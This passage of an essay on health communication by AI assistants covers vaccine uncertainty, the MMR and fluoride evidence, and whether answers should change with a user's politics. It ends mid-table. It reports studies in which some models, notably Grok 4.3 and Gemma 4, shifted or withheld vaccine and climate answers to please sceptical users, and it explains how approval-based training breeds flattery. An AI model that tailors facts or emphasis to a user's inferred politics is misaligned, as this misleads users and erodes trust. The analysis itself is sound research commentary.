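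Other research supports this. *Meta-summaries effective for improving awareness and understanding of COVID-19 vaccine safety research* reports an experiment that included 863 unvaccinated people, who rated summaries of the safety research as slightly more trustworthy than information from the CDC's vaccine safety page. They were also more likely to conclude from the summaries that the vaccines were safer than they had thought. In *Assessment of German Public Attitudes Toward Health Communications*, most respondents preferred officials to be open about scientific uncertainty, and openness seemed especially good at motivating people who doubted the government's COVID-19 measures.

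*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 91% blamed messages they could not understand and 61% felt that key information was missing. However, people are not always good at explaining their own opinions, and the survey had no comparison group. When respondents ranked sample messages, they found one that gave benefits and harms in absolute numbers no more trustworthy than one that gave only a relative benefit.

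More trust does not necessarily lead to more vaccination. *Infographics on risks associated with COVID-19* reports that a chart of benefits and risks made the AstraZeneca vaccine seem less risky to Germans without making them more willing to get it. Firm refusers may not take in the figures at all. In *COVID-19 vaccine refusal is driven by deliberate ignorance and cognitive distortions*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Pachur studied which facts about vaccines 1,200 Americans chose to look at. They attribute refusal partly to people avoiding information and partly to their distorted use of what they did see.

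### When the first figure turns out to be wrong

Most experiments end before anything goes wrong, so they may miss the main benefit of admitting uncertainty. Two British experiments from late 2020 added a second stage in which the news got worse.

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half heard that it was 60% effective and would significantly drive down infections. The rest heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that it would "hopefully" drive infections down. At first, the two groups trusted the representative equally. They then learned that the best research put effectiveness closer to 40%. Trust fell in both groups, but it ended about a third of a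 standard deviation lower among those who had heard the confident version. That group's willingness to be vaccinated also fell further.

The new figure fell outside even the cautious speaker's range. People may have forgiven this because the speaker had admitted that some things were not yet known, or because the speaker had promised less. The researchers changed the range, the explanation and the promise together, so they could not tell how much each one mattered.

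Stedtnitz and colleagues isolated the effect of giving a range. Their 2,165 participants read an estimate of either the vaccine's effectiveness or its risk of serious side effects. Some saw a single figure, some saw the same figure with a range, and some saw the figure, the range and an explanation of why the figure could not be exact. The range did not reduce willingness to have the vaccine. The only negative effect came from the explanation of the safety estimate, which mentioned that side effects might appear later and lowered perceived safety by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale.

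Everyone then read an update that put the figure at the bad end of the range. People who had seen a range for effectiveness were more willing to have the vaccine than those who had seen a single figure, and more likely to say they had expected the update. For side effects, the benefit of having seen a range was similar but not quite statistically significant. The risk had risen from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, and many people may have seen little difference between such small numbers.

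Both experiments took place in a single sitting and measured intentions. Their participants came from an online panel in a country where all the main parties supported vaccination, so American readers might react differently.

### Useful uncertainty and blanket warnings

How a speaker expresses uncertainty seems to matter more than whether they express it. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by van der Bles and colleagues, which found that giving a numerical range left trust intact, while describing the uncertainty in words reduced it. They also discuss a 2022 experiment by Kelp and colleagues, in which an uncertain message made people less willing to be vaccinated, especially those who were already reluctant. But the uncertain message gave no numbers, while the more certain one promised 100% protection against severe illness, so vagueness or bad news could explain the result.

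An assistant can usefully express uncertainty by giving a range, saying how good the evidence is, or naming a question that researchers have not answered, such as how long a new vaccine's protection lasts. Readers can then see which part of the answer might change. Describing evidence as weak can lower trust in a claim, according to research that Kerr and colleagues cite, but readers should trust a weakly supported claim less.

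Expressing more uncertainty than the evidence supports can also mislead people. The CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism is an example. In *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), Böhm and colleagues tested its effect on 2,989 Americans. One group read the old wording, another read the new claim that studies have "not ruled out" a link, and a third read neither. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, people who read the new wording thought vaccines were riskier, trusted the CDC less and were more inclined to conspiracy-based reasoning, and the effect was similar whatever their politics.

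The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) explains that the researchers do not oppose openness about uncertainty, but want officials to present any doubt in the context of all the evidence. The phrase "not ruled out" doesn't provide that context, because it can describe both a claim that large studies have contradicted and one that nobody has studied.

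Blanket disclaimers have a similar weakness. A line such as "AI can make mistakes" appears under both sound and invented answers, so it cannot help a reader tell them apart. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether fuller warnings work better. They assigned 116 Americans to see only that line and 384 to read a series of cards about the risks of AI, each with an example of a bad health answer. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations, with answers by GPT-5.2.

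The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards organised around health risks lowered it more than general ones. But people did not become more confident about when to rely on AI. Many wrote that they would check important information, but few wrote what they would check or how. Trust fell most among the people who knew least about how the models work, and these people had also trusted the models most to begin with. Lower trust may have been an improvement for them, though the researchers did not test whether anyone made better decisions.

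These warnings were about the assistant, not the treatments it described, so the result does not show that mentioning a vaccine's side effects would make an answer less credible. It does suggest that an assistant should say which particular claims it is unsure about. If it says, "I may be out of date on your state's school requirements, so check its health department's website," a parent knows what to check and where.

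### Mistakes that gave people a reason for distrust

Some distrust of health authorities is a reasonable response to what they have said. On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans to stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public from the coronavirus. In the same message he warned that a shortage would endanger health workers, and many readers wondered why masks would protect nurses but not them. On 3 April the CDC advised everyone to cover their faces in public.

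In February, hospitals were short of masks, and trials of masks against flu outside hospitals had given unclear results. Early reports suggested that people without symptoms could spread the virus, but nobody knew how often they did. An accurate message would have been that masks might help a little, that the evidence was poor, and that health workers needed them more. Adams instead treated a lack of good evidence for masks as evidence that they did not work. Officials later overstated the evidence for masks. In September 2020 the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, told senators that a mask might protect him more reliably than a vaccine, although no study had shown this.

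Officials also overstated how well COVID-19 vaccines prevented infection. On 29 March 2021 Redfield's successor, Rochelle Walensky, said in a television interview that CDC data suggested "vaccinated people do not carry the virus". The agency had just published a study of 3,950 health workers and other essential workers, in which full vaccination cut infections by 90%, with a plausible range of 68% to 97%. That was strong evidence that vaccination would reduce spread, but many vaccinated people could still be infected. The original vaccine trials had mainly measured illness, not transmission. The CDC qualified Walensky's remark within days, but in July President Biden told an audience that vaccinated people would not get COVID-19. Shortly afterwards, the CDC reported an outbreak in Massachusetts in which about three-quarters of 469 cases were in fully vaccinated people.

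The claim failed partly because of bad luck, as the Delta variant spread more easily than earlier strains and protection against infection faded with time. But it was too strong even on the evidence of March 2021. An assistant should distinguish the bad luck from the overstatement, since people can fairly blame an official for ignoring a known range but not for failing to foresee a new variant.

In other cases the vaccine itself did harm. Pandemrix, a vaccine that several European countries used against swine flu in 2009 and 2010, caused narcolepsy, a lasting sleep disorder, in roughly one in 16,000 vaccinated Finnish children and teenagers. *Why do parents refuse childhood vaccination?* reports that this episode was an important source of distrust for many Finnish parents who refuse vaccines, although Finns generally have high trust in their institutions. Treating those parents as victims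 of misinformation would be inaccurate and insulting.

*No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* offers some reassurance that an assistant won't put people off good advice by bringing up such mistakes. German researchers showed people real statements by scientists about COVID-19 that later proved either mostly right or mostly wrong. In a pretest, the wrong statements clearly lowered trust in science. In the main experiment, the researchers found no causal effect of trust in science on people's intentions to protect themselves.

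To describe an old error fairly, an assistant can say what the official claimed and when, what the evidence showed at the time, and how the claim was corrected. It should then explain whether the advice in question rests on the same kind of evidence. Suppose a user writes that officials lied about the COVID-19 vaccine stopping transmission, so there is no reason to believe them about measles. The assistant could reply:

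> Some officials did overstate it. In March 2021 the head of the CDC said vaccinated people don't carry the virus, but the agency's own study showed far fewer infections, not zero. The CDC qualified the statement within days, and protection against infection later faded. That's a good reason to be careful with confident claims about a new vaccine. But measles vaccines have been used since the 1960s, and studies from many countries have found that two doses prevent about 96% of cases. I can show you those studies so you don't have to take the CDC's word for it.

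The assistant doesn't say that Walensky "lied", because it cannot know what she believed, but it doesn't defend her statement either. It also limits the loss of trust to the kind of claim that failed. Someone who catches an official exaggerating about a new vaccine learns something about how officials talk under pressure, but very little about a vaccine that researchers have studied for decades.

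### An example: is the MMR vaccine dangerous?

A parent who asks this has probably heard the autism claim. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) reports that 61% of parents had heard it. An assistant can firmly dismiss that claim, but the vaccine can cause some harms, and the parent needs to know how common they are.

The table lists them beside the harms of measles. The vaccine figures come mostly from a 2021 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, and the measles figures from the CDC's long-standing guidance for doctors.

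| Outcome | Per 100,000 doses of MMR | Per 100,000 people with measles |
|---|---|---|
| High fever | 5,000 to 15,000 | Nearly everyone |
| Seizure | 25 to 90 | 600 to 700 |
| Low platelet count, which can cause bruising or bleeding | 2 or 3 | More common than after the vaccine |
| Severe allergic reaction | Fewer than 2 | Does not apply |
| Pneumonia | No known link | Up to 5,000 among children |
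| Swelling of the brain | No increase found | About 100 |
| Death | None shown in healthy people | 100 to 300 among children |

The range for seizures reflects a disagreement between sources. The CDC's figure is about one in 3,000 to 4,000 doses. Cochrane's is one in 1,150 to 1,700, and it includes a combined vaccine that also covers chickenpox and causes more fevers. Between 2% and 4% of children have a seizure from a fever before age five, whether or not they have had the vaccine.

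The two columns are not directly comparable, because every vaccinated child gets the dose but not every unvaccinated child gets measles. An assistant should be ready for the possibility that a sceptical parent will notice this. If an unvaccinated child has a 1 in 100 chance of catching measles while growing up, then among 100,000 such children, 1,000 would catch it, about 200 would go to hospital, six or seven would have a seizure, and one to three would die. Vaccinating all 100,000 would prevent nearly all of that but cause 25 to 90 seizures from the first dose. Where measles is rare, the vaccine therefore causes more seizures than it prevents. Parents who vaccinate accept a small risk of a frightening seizure that very rarely does lasting harm, in return for protection against a smaller risk of death or brain damage. The risk of catching measles also rises as more families decline the vaccine,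 and before the vaccine existed, nearly every child caught measles.

A reassuring answer might read:

> No, the MMR vaccine is safe and effective. Side effects are mild, and millions of children have had it without any problems. Vaccination is the best way to protect your child.

The conclusion is right, but a seizure is not a mild side effect to the parent who sees it. An evasive answer might read:

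> All vaccines can have side effects, and every child is different. People's views on this vary. I'm an AI and can't give medical advice, so I suggest speaking to your doctor.

Nothing in it is plainly false, yet it gives the parent no information and suggests that the vaccine's safety is a matter of opinion. It is also useless to someone who has no doctor. A candid answer would be longer:

> For a healthy child, no, and measles is far more dangerous. The vaccine often causes a fever, and between 1 in 1,150 and 1 in 4,000 doses lead to a seizure from that fever, usually one to two weeks after the shot. A seizure needs medical attention, though these very rarely do lasting harm. About 1 dose in 40,000 causes a low platelet count, which usually clears up by itself, and severe allergic reactions are rarer still. The vaccine does not cause autism. About 1 in 5 unvaccinated people who catch measles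 need hospital care, and the disease kills 1 to 3 of every 1,000 children who get it. Children with a seriously weakened immune system, or a past severe reaction to the vaccine, shouldn't have it. Does either apply to your child?

No experiment has compared these three answers. Based on the evidence from Petersen and colleagues, the seizure figure might deter some parents who would have accepted the reassuring answer. Kerr and colleagues found no such effect, but their balanced text mentioned mostly minor side effects. A trial of MMR answers would therefore need to measure whether parents vaccinate as well as whom they trust.

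It would also need to follow families whose children react badly to the vaccine. Of every 100,000 parents who read the reassuring answer and vaccinate, at least 25 will see their child have a seizure, a risk the answer left out. Parents who read the candid answer and see the same reaction will know what is happening and what to do, and will have less reason to think anyone hid the risk from them.

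## Should the answer change with the user's politics?

An assistant could give any parent the candid answer about MMR. But it often knows more about a user than the question reveals, because people mention their views in conversation and some assistants remember earlier chats. It could use this to answer a Republican and a Democrat differently. Both should get the same facts and the same information that could change their decision. Wording and examples can vary, but the user's stated concerns are a better guide to these than the user's party. In tests from 2026, most assistants kept to the evidence on vaccines whatever the user thought of vaccines, but one did not.

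### Facts, emphasis and wording

Suppose an assistant tells a Democratic parent that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism and tells a Republican parent that scientists are still unsure. The vaccine works the same way in both families' children, so one of the answers is wrong. The Republican parent's politics cannot justify the false answer, even if it makes that parent more willing to keep talking.

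Emphasis is harder to judge than accuracy, because an assistant can mislead without writing a false sentence. It could tell a parent from one party mostly about seizures after vaccination and a parent from the other mostly about deaths from measles. A parent whose child has a weakened immune system needs to know that the child shouldn't have the vaccine, and a family about to travel may need to know about early doses, but party membership doesn't change what a parent needs to know. If a fact could change a reasonable parent's decision, the assistant should give it to parents of either party.

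Changes in wording and examples are the easiest to defend. An assistant can tell a parent that vaccination protects their own child or that it protects a classmate with leukaemia. Both are true, and the parent may find one more relevant. But rewording can accidentally change a claim, as it did with some of the headlines that Feroz and Kunst had a model rewrite for conservatives.

### Do assistants change their answers now?

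*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six systems in 7,500 conversations. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned view over several messages, asked a question about the topic, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism, and pineapple on pizza, a control with nothing at stake. Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 10.

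All six systems condemned Nazism whoever was asking. On climate change, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 gave sceptics nearly the same answers as everyone else. Google's Gemma 4 mostly kept to the science when it answered, but took no position in almost half of its replies to sceptics. Grok 4.3 accommodated sceptics most. On a scale where 10 is full agreement with the scientific consensus, its first answers to users who had revealed nothing averaged 9.6, while its answers to strong sceptics averaged 6.8. It usually accepted that humans cause climate change but played down how serious it is. It sided with sceptics outright in about a quarter of its answers to them.

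Timoneda also ran a test on vaccine safety, with another 5,400 answers. Users ranged over five levels, from strongly sceptical of vaccine safety to strongly accepting of the evidence. Scores in the table run from 0 (the answer was anti-vaccine) to 10 (it called vaccines safe and effective). The third column shows the average rise in score with each step from sceptical to accepting.

| System | First answer when the user had revealed nothing | Change per step | Answers to sceptics |
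|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.80 | 0.06 | Nearly the same as to others |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.44 | 0.00 | 9.87 or higher, as for every group that stated a view |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9.62 | 0.05 | Nearly the same as to others |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.00 | 0.24 | 8.67 for moderate sceptics |
| Gemma 4 | 10.00 | 0.61 | About 8, with no position in 47% of replies to strong sceptics |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.98 | 0.70 | 5.21 for strong sceptics, 3.71 for moderate ones |

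Grok's average for moderate sceptics is below the midpoint, so those users got answers that leaned against vaccines. Gemma's behaviour is also a problem, although Timoneda counts it among the five systems that held firm. It was least likely to give a clear answer to the parents with the strongest doubts, and some of them may have taken its silence as evidence for those doubts.

GPT-5.5 was the only judge of the vaccine answers, so those scores are less certain than the ones for climate change. The users had also revealed their doubts about vaccines but not their party, so a Republican who has never mentioned vaccines might get the same answer as a Democrat, even from Grok. Timoneda tested whether accommodation spreads to new subjects by having users who had discussed abortion ask about gun control. Only Grok's answers moved towards the view on gun control that the user's earlier comments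 suggested, and that result was no longer significant when Claude was the only judge.

The systems differed far more on abortion, where the answer depends on values. GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position. On a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, its answers averaged 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives. Gemma never took a position. Claude took one in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives but in 5% or less of its answers to any other group. Users would not notice these differences, because each person sees only their own conversation.

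These results may not hold for newer models. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated both sides on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released new models since the tests.

### Opinions, labels and memory

A user can reveal their politics by arguing for a position or by naming a group they belong to. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the two. They wrote 450 short news items about policy, each with evidence for both the left and the right, and asked each of 13 models to comment on them under four conditions: with no information about the user, with a profile of the user's political group (such as "Committed Conservatives"), with a first-person opinion that named no group, and with both.

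The group profile alone moved all 13 models' answers towards what such a person would probably think. The models that responded most to profiles tended to respond least to stated opinions. On a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), Kimi-K2.5's responses to right-wing and left-wing profiles differed by 15.8 points, but the model moved slightly away from users' stated opinions. For Llama-3.3-70B, the gap was 4.6 points for profiles and 10.3 for opinions. A developer who tested only one kind of cue could therefore pass a model that fails badly on the other.

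Fu and colleagues also found that, with no information about the user, 9% of responses gave one side's facts or arguments but left out the other's. That rose to 20% with the user's profile, 28% with the user's opinion and 39% with both. The profile moved the models' positions while leaving fewer visible signs of bias, so users may find the shift harder to notice.

Some models followed the user's profile even when it conflicted with the opinion the user gave. When a user with a conservative profile gave a left-wing opinion, both Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost 7 points to the right. They relied on a generalisation about the group even though the person had just told them something different.

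The instructions in this experiment may have exaggerated the effect. The researchers asked the models for an opinion, told them the analysis was for a user with the given background, and told them not to mention it. The items were also about policy, not medical facts.

Earlier models also responded to short identity labels. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Some questions began with a phrase such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". Every model's answers changed to some degree, most in Google's Gemini models and least in OpenAI's GPT models. The changes may have been only in order, emphasis or wording, so the result does not show that the models altered facts.

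Memory may add to the problem by giving an assistant weeks of hints about what a person thinks. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of real interactions from 38 people. Adding a memory profile of the user raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's tendency to agree too readily by 45%. The earlier interactions made models reflect a user's viewpoint more only when the models could correctly infer it from them. Timoneda's scripted users had no such history, so the audit may understate how much assistants accommodate people who have used them for months.

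### How training on approval produces accommodation

A model can learn to agree with users without being instructed to. Developers first train it to predict text and then show it examples of questions with good answers. In the next stage, as Timoneda describes it, the model writes several answers to the same question and people rank them from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. The developers then adjust the first model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

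People tend to like answers that agree with them. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally accurate answers and pick the one that agrees with the user 55 times out of 100. A reward model trained on those choices will score agreement slightly higher. Training then pushes the assistant towards higher-scoring answers, so a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the assistant. Sharma and colleagues examined real comparisons of this kind in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

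In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

Developers can counter the habit of agreeing with users by rewarding accuracy and penalising agreement with false claims. They seem to have done so selectively. All six systems in Timoneda's audit took the user's side on pineapple pizza, including the ones that refused to discuss abortion, so they were able to adapt to the user even though they held back on other subjects. Timoneda argues that strong evidence makes a firm answer easier for a developer to defend. If so, assistants may be relatively unlikely to agree with false claims about vaccines and autism,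 but much more likely to agree with a new rumour about an obscure drug.

### The case for adapting

People with different politics often give different reasons for the same choice. Conservatives tend to put more weight than liberals on loyalty, authority and purity, while liberals rely more on care and fairness. An argument that uses only the speaker's values may mean little to a listener who doesn't share them. Moral reframing means arguing for the same conclusion from the listener's values.

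In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), Feinberg and Willer found that conservatives who read about pollution contaminating air, water and people's bodies supported environmental protection about as much as liberals did. A message about harm and care left the usual gap between the two groups. Moral framing could also matter for vaccines. In *Association of moral values with vaccine hesitancy* (2017), Amin and colleagues found that the most hesitant American parents were about twice as likely as others to strongly emphasize purity and liberty. Vaccine messages usually appeal to care and fairness, so they may not address what worries these parents. But the study was a survey, and it does not show that a message about liberty would persuade them.

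Later research gives reasons for doubt. In *Past-focused environmental comparisons promote proenvironmental outcomes for conservatives* (2016), Baldwin and Lammers reported that conservatives became nearly as willing as liberals to fight climate change when a message compared today's environment with the past instead of the future. Two replications in 2021 did not confirm the benefit: *Do past-focused environmental messages promote pro-environmentalism to conservatives?* by Kim, Hammond and Milfont, and *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism* by Stanley and colleagues. These replications concern one kind of reframing and do not refute Feinberg and Willer, but they show that a striking result from a few small studies can fail to replicate.

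The most relevant test for assistants found no clear benefit from tailoring messages to the reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 personal and political details about some of their 8,587 participants and had it write messages on four political issues. Tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In later British experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, personalisation added less than one point on average. An assistant that reframed every health answer to suit the user's party would risk stereotyping people for little or no gain.

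Motivational interviewing offers a better model because it adapts to what a person says and doesn't require knowing how they vote. The psychologist William Miller developed it for people with alcohol problems, and nurses and doctors now use it with parents who are hesitant about vaccines. The nurse asks what the parent has heard, restates the concern to check for misunderstandings, asks permission before giving information, and then asks what the parent makes of it.

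There is some evidence that motivational interviewing raises vaccination rates. Gagneur and colleagues offered new mothers in a Quebec maternity ward one session with a trained counsellor (*A postpartum vaccination promotion intervention using motivational interviewing techniques improves short-term vaccine coverage*, 2018). At seven months, the share of their babies with all the recommended vaccines was about 7 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. In Colorado, Dempsey and colleagues randomly assigned 16 clinics to train their staff or continue as usual (*Effect of a Health Care Professional Communication Training Intervention on Adolescent Human Papillomavirus Vaccination*, 2018). The share of adolescents starting the HPV vaccine rose by 9.5 percentage points more in the clinics with training. Those clinics also received fact sheets and other materials, so the interviewing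 style may not explain the whole difference.

An assistant may not be able to reproduce this. The Hong Kong trial of a chatbot built on motivational interviewing found no significant effect on hesitancy, and a nurse in a maternity ward has a standing that software lacks. Motivational interviewing is also meant to help the person change. That suits a decision about measles vaccination, where the evidence clearly favours one choice, better than one about fluoride or a delayed hepatitis B dose, where reasonable parents can settle on either option. An assistant can still ask what worries someone before explaining.

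### The case against adapting

A user's party is a poor guide to their opinion of a particular treatment. Most Republicans vaccinate their children, and some Democrats refuse. A Republican nurse who asks about vaccine side effects may want trial data, and could reasonably be insulted by a short speech about freedom. A wrong guess can also do more harm than a right one does good. *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013) found that voters rarely preferred messages aimed at their own group to general ones, and that voters who got a message meant for another group punished the candidate for it. Those were election messages, but party leaders' endorsements of COVID-19 vaccines carried a similar risk.

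Tailoring can also become manipulation. A doctor who offers numbing cream to a patient who fears needles is responding to that patient's needs. But if the doctor calls the vaccine American-made because the patient is patriotic, the doctor is using a loyalty that has nothing to do with whether the vaccine works. The patient might make a good choice for a bad reason, and someone else could use the same loyalty to sell a useless supplement. It helps to ask whether the speaker could explain the tailoring to the listener without embarrassment. A doctor could easily say "I mentioned the cream because you said you hate needles," but would be embarrassed to say "I mentioned America because you sounded conservative."

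Users can also compare answers. Suppose a married couple with different politics each ask about a vaccine for their daughter, and one gets an answer mostly about the risks while the other gets one mostly about the benefits. They would have good reason to trust neither answer, even if both were accurate. No experiment has measured how much trust users lose when they discover such a difference. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings of party bias made ChatGPT less persuasive, and seeing two conflicting answers would make such a warning easier to believe.

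These objections apply mainly to tailoring based on party. They are much weaker when the assistant openly responds to a concern the user has stated, because it doesn't have to guess the user's concerns or hide that it is tailoring its answer.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behaviour, states that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and that a model should not change its position just to agree with the user. The model may still acknowledge why someone holds a view. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reports that OpenAI wanted models to represent significant viewpoints from reliable sources fairly on contested topics, without an editorial stance. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* also lists a rule against targeted political manipulation.

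OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A new subsection covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the advice as using what the model knows about the user without overgeneralising, and doing so silently or naturally where possible. In the new text, OpenAI also criticises models that aim for immediate approval or privately decide what someone "really" wants.

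Anthropic published its equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest even when the truth is unwelcome, and to avoid creating false impressions through selective emphasis or misleading framing. Claude may choose what to emphasise out of compassion, as long as it does not mislead. On political questions where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is unclear, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its own opinions to itself. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly. Anthropic's test for manipulation is much like the one above. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling people how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

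Both companies therefore rule out changing the facts to suit the user and give models some freedom over wording, but they give less guidance on emphasis. Timoneda points out that neither the December 2025 version of the Model Spec nor Anthropic's 2025 post on political even-handedness explained how to treat a user whose politics the system had inferred. OpenAI's new warning against overgeneralising comes closer to addressing this, since guessing a parent's view of vaccines from their party is a clear example of overgeneralising. But a model could follow all these rules as it understood them and still emphasise different true facts for each user, because it has to judge when a choice of emphasis becomes misleading.

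OpenAI's advice to use context silently also needs an exception. An assistant that remembers a peanut allergy can leave peanuts out of a recipe without saying why, and the user loses nothing. But if it leaves out a health risk because it remembers the user's party, the user can't object to a choice they don't know about. Developers could adopt the rule that a user's politics are never a reason to add or omit a fact in a health answer, and that when an assistant adapts to a concern, it should mention the concern.

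Written rules only help if models follow them, and OpenAI admits that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The companies' own checks may also miss this problem. For example, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that varies the political slant of the question but not what the model knows about the person asking.

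### An example: fluoride in drinking water

Many American towns add fluoride to tap water to prevent tooth decay, at a recommended level of 0.7 milligrams per litre. Utah and Florida banned the practice in 2025. Kennedy opposes fluoridation, while the American Dental Association and the AAP support it.

Each side will find something to dislike in the evidence on fluoridated water. In 2024 the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, concluded with moderate confidence that fluoride levels above 1.5 milligrams per litre are linked to lower IQ in children. It found too little evidence to decide about 0.7 milligrams per litre, the level recommended in the United States. In *Childhood fluoride exposure and cognition across the life course* (2025), Warren and colleagues followed a large sample of American students and found no sign that fluoride at recommended levels had lowered their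 test scores. Fluoridation prevents less tooth decay than it used to, probably because most toothpaste now contains fluoride. A 2024 Cochrane review estimated from studies since 1975 that it prevents decay in an average of about a quarter of a baby tooth per child, though the true figure could be close to zero.

Suppose two neighbours ask the same assistant whether the fluoride in their water is safe for their children and whether the town should keep adding it. One has mentioned voting Republican and objects to officials putting anything in the water without asking. The other has mentioned campaigning for Democrats and worries about local children who never see a dentist. Both answers could begin in the same way:

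> At the usual US level of 0.7 milligrams per litre, studies have not shown that fluoride harms children's brains. A 2024 federal review linked levels above 1.5 to lower IQ, but found too little evidence to judge the effect of 0.7. Fluoride can also leave faint white marks on teeth. It prevents some decay, though probably less than it did before fluoride toothpaste. Whether the town should add fluoride depends partly on your values. Supporters say it helps children who rarely see a dentist, though studies haven't settled whether it narrows the gap in dental health between rich and poor. Opponents say families should decide for themselves, and avoiding fluoridated water takes some effort and money.

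The Republican's answer could then continue:

> You said you want this to be your own choice. A reverse-osmosis filter removes most of the fluoride, but an ordinary filter jug doesn't. If you filter it out, brushing twice a day with fluoride toothpaste becomes more important.

The Democrat's answer could end differently:

> You mentioned children who don't see a dentist. Many children's doctors can brush on a fluoride varnish during a check-up, and Medicaid covers it for young children. That would help whether or not the town keeps fluoride in the water.

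| Part of the answer | May it differ between the two users? |
|---|---|
| What studies show about IQ at 0.7 and above 1.5 milligrams per litre | No |
| The size of the benefit, and the white marks | No |
| The main argument on each side, with its weakness | No, though either side can come first |
| Practical advice | Yes, if it follows from a concern the user has stated |
| Tone and examples | Yes, if every claim stays the same |

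An accommodating assistant could have misled both neighbours without saying anything false. It could have told the Republican about the IQ finding without giving the fluoride level at which it applied, and told the Democrat that dentists support fluoridation without mentioning the federal review. Each would have gone to the next town meeting with only part of the evidence and probably thought the other was badly informed.

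If the neighbours had revealed only their parties, the assistant would have had no reason to end its answers differently. Voters in Portland, Oregon, one of the most liberal cities in the country, rejected fluoridation in 2013, so a Democrat may well be the one who wants the filter. The assistant could give both neighbours the shared answer and ask what worries them about the water.

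## How should fairness across audiences be measured?

If an assistant ends its answers about fluoride differently for two neighbours, its developer needs to check that neither loses out. The developer could check whether the answers are equally accurate, whether the neighbours find them equally credible, or how much each neighbour learns. These measures can conflict, and people can find a false answer more credible than a true one. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic have published don't settle how to measure fairness in health answers. They mostly check how a model handles opposing political positions, using another model to grade the responses, and neither company asked Republicans and Democrats what they had learned from the answers.

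### Six possible measures

Suppose researchers ask people how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that the MMR vaccine causes autism. The evidence puts the right answer very close to 0, so someone who replies 50 has an error of about 50. The researchers ask again after the person has read an assistant's answer. The fall in error is the gain in accurate belief:

gain = starting error − final error

A real experiment would also subtract any change in the comparison group.

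With two groups of readers, A and B, an assistant could be fair in at least six senses:

| Measure | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | The same share of the checkable claims in each group's answers is correct | accuracy A = accuracy B |
| Equal credibility | Both groups give the same average credibility rating, so the credibility gap is zero | rating A − rating B = 0 |
| Equal gain | Both groups' errors fall by the same amount | gain A = gain B |
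| Equal final error | Both groups end up equally close to the evidence | final error A = final error B |
| Best worst-group gain | The group that learns less still learns as much as possible | choose the answer with the largest value of min(gain A, gain B) |
| Equal acceptance and rejection | Both groups accept the same share of true statements and reject the same share of false ones | true accepted A = true accepted B, and false rejected A = false rejected B |

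### Equal gains and equal final errors conflict

Final error is starting error minus gain. Subtracting group B's final error from group A's therefore gives:

final error A − final error B = (starting error A − starting error B) − (gain A − gain B)

If both groups gain equally, they end exactly as far apart as they started. For them to end with equal errors, their gains must differ by as much as their starting errors did. So no answer can give both equal gains and equal final errors to groups that start with different errors.

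In this invented example, a developer tries three styles of answer on two groups. Group A starts with an error of 20 and group B with an error of 50.

| Style | Gain A | Gain B | Average gain | Smaller gain | Final error A | Final error B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 46 |
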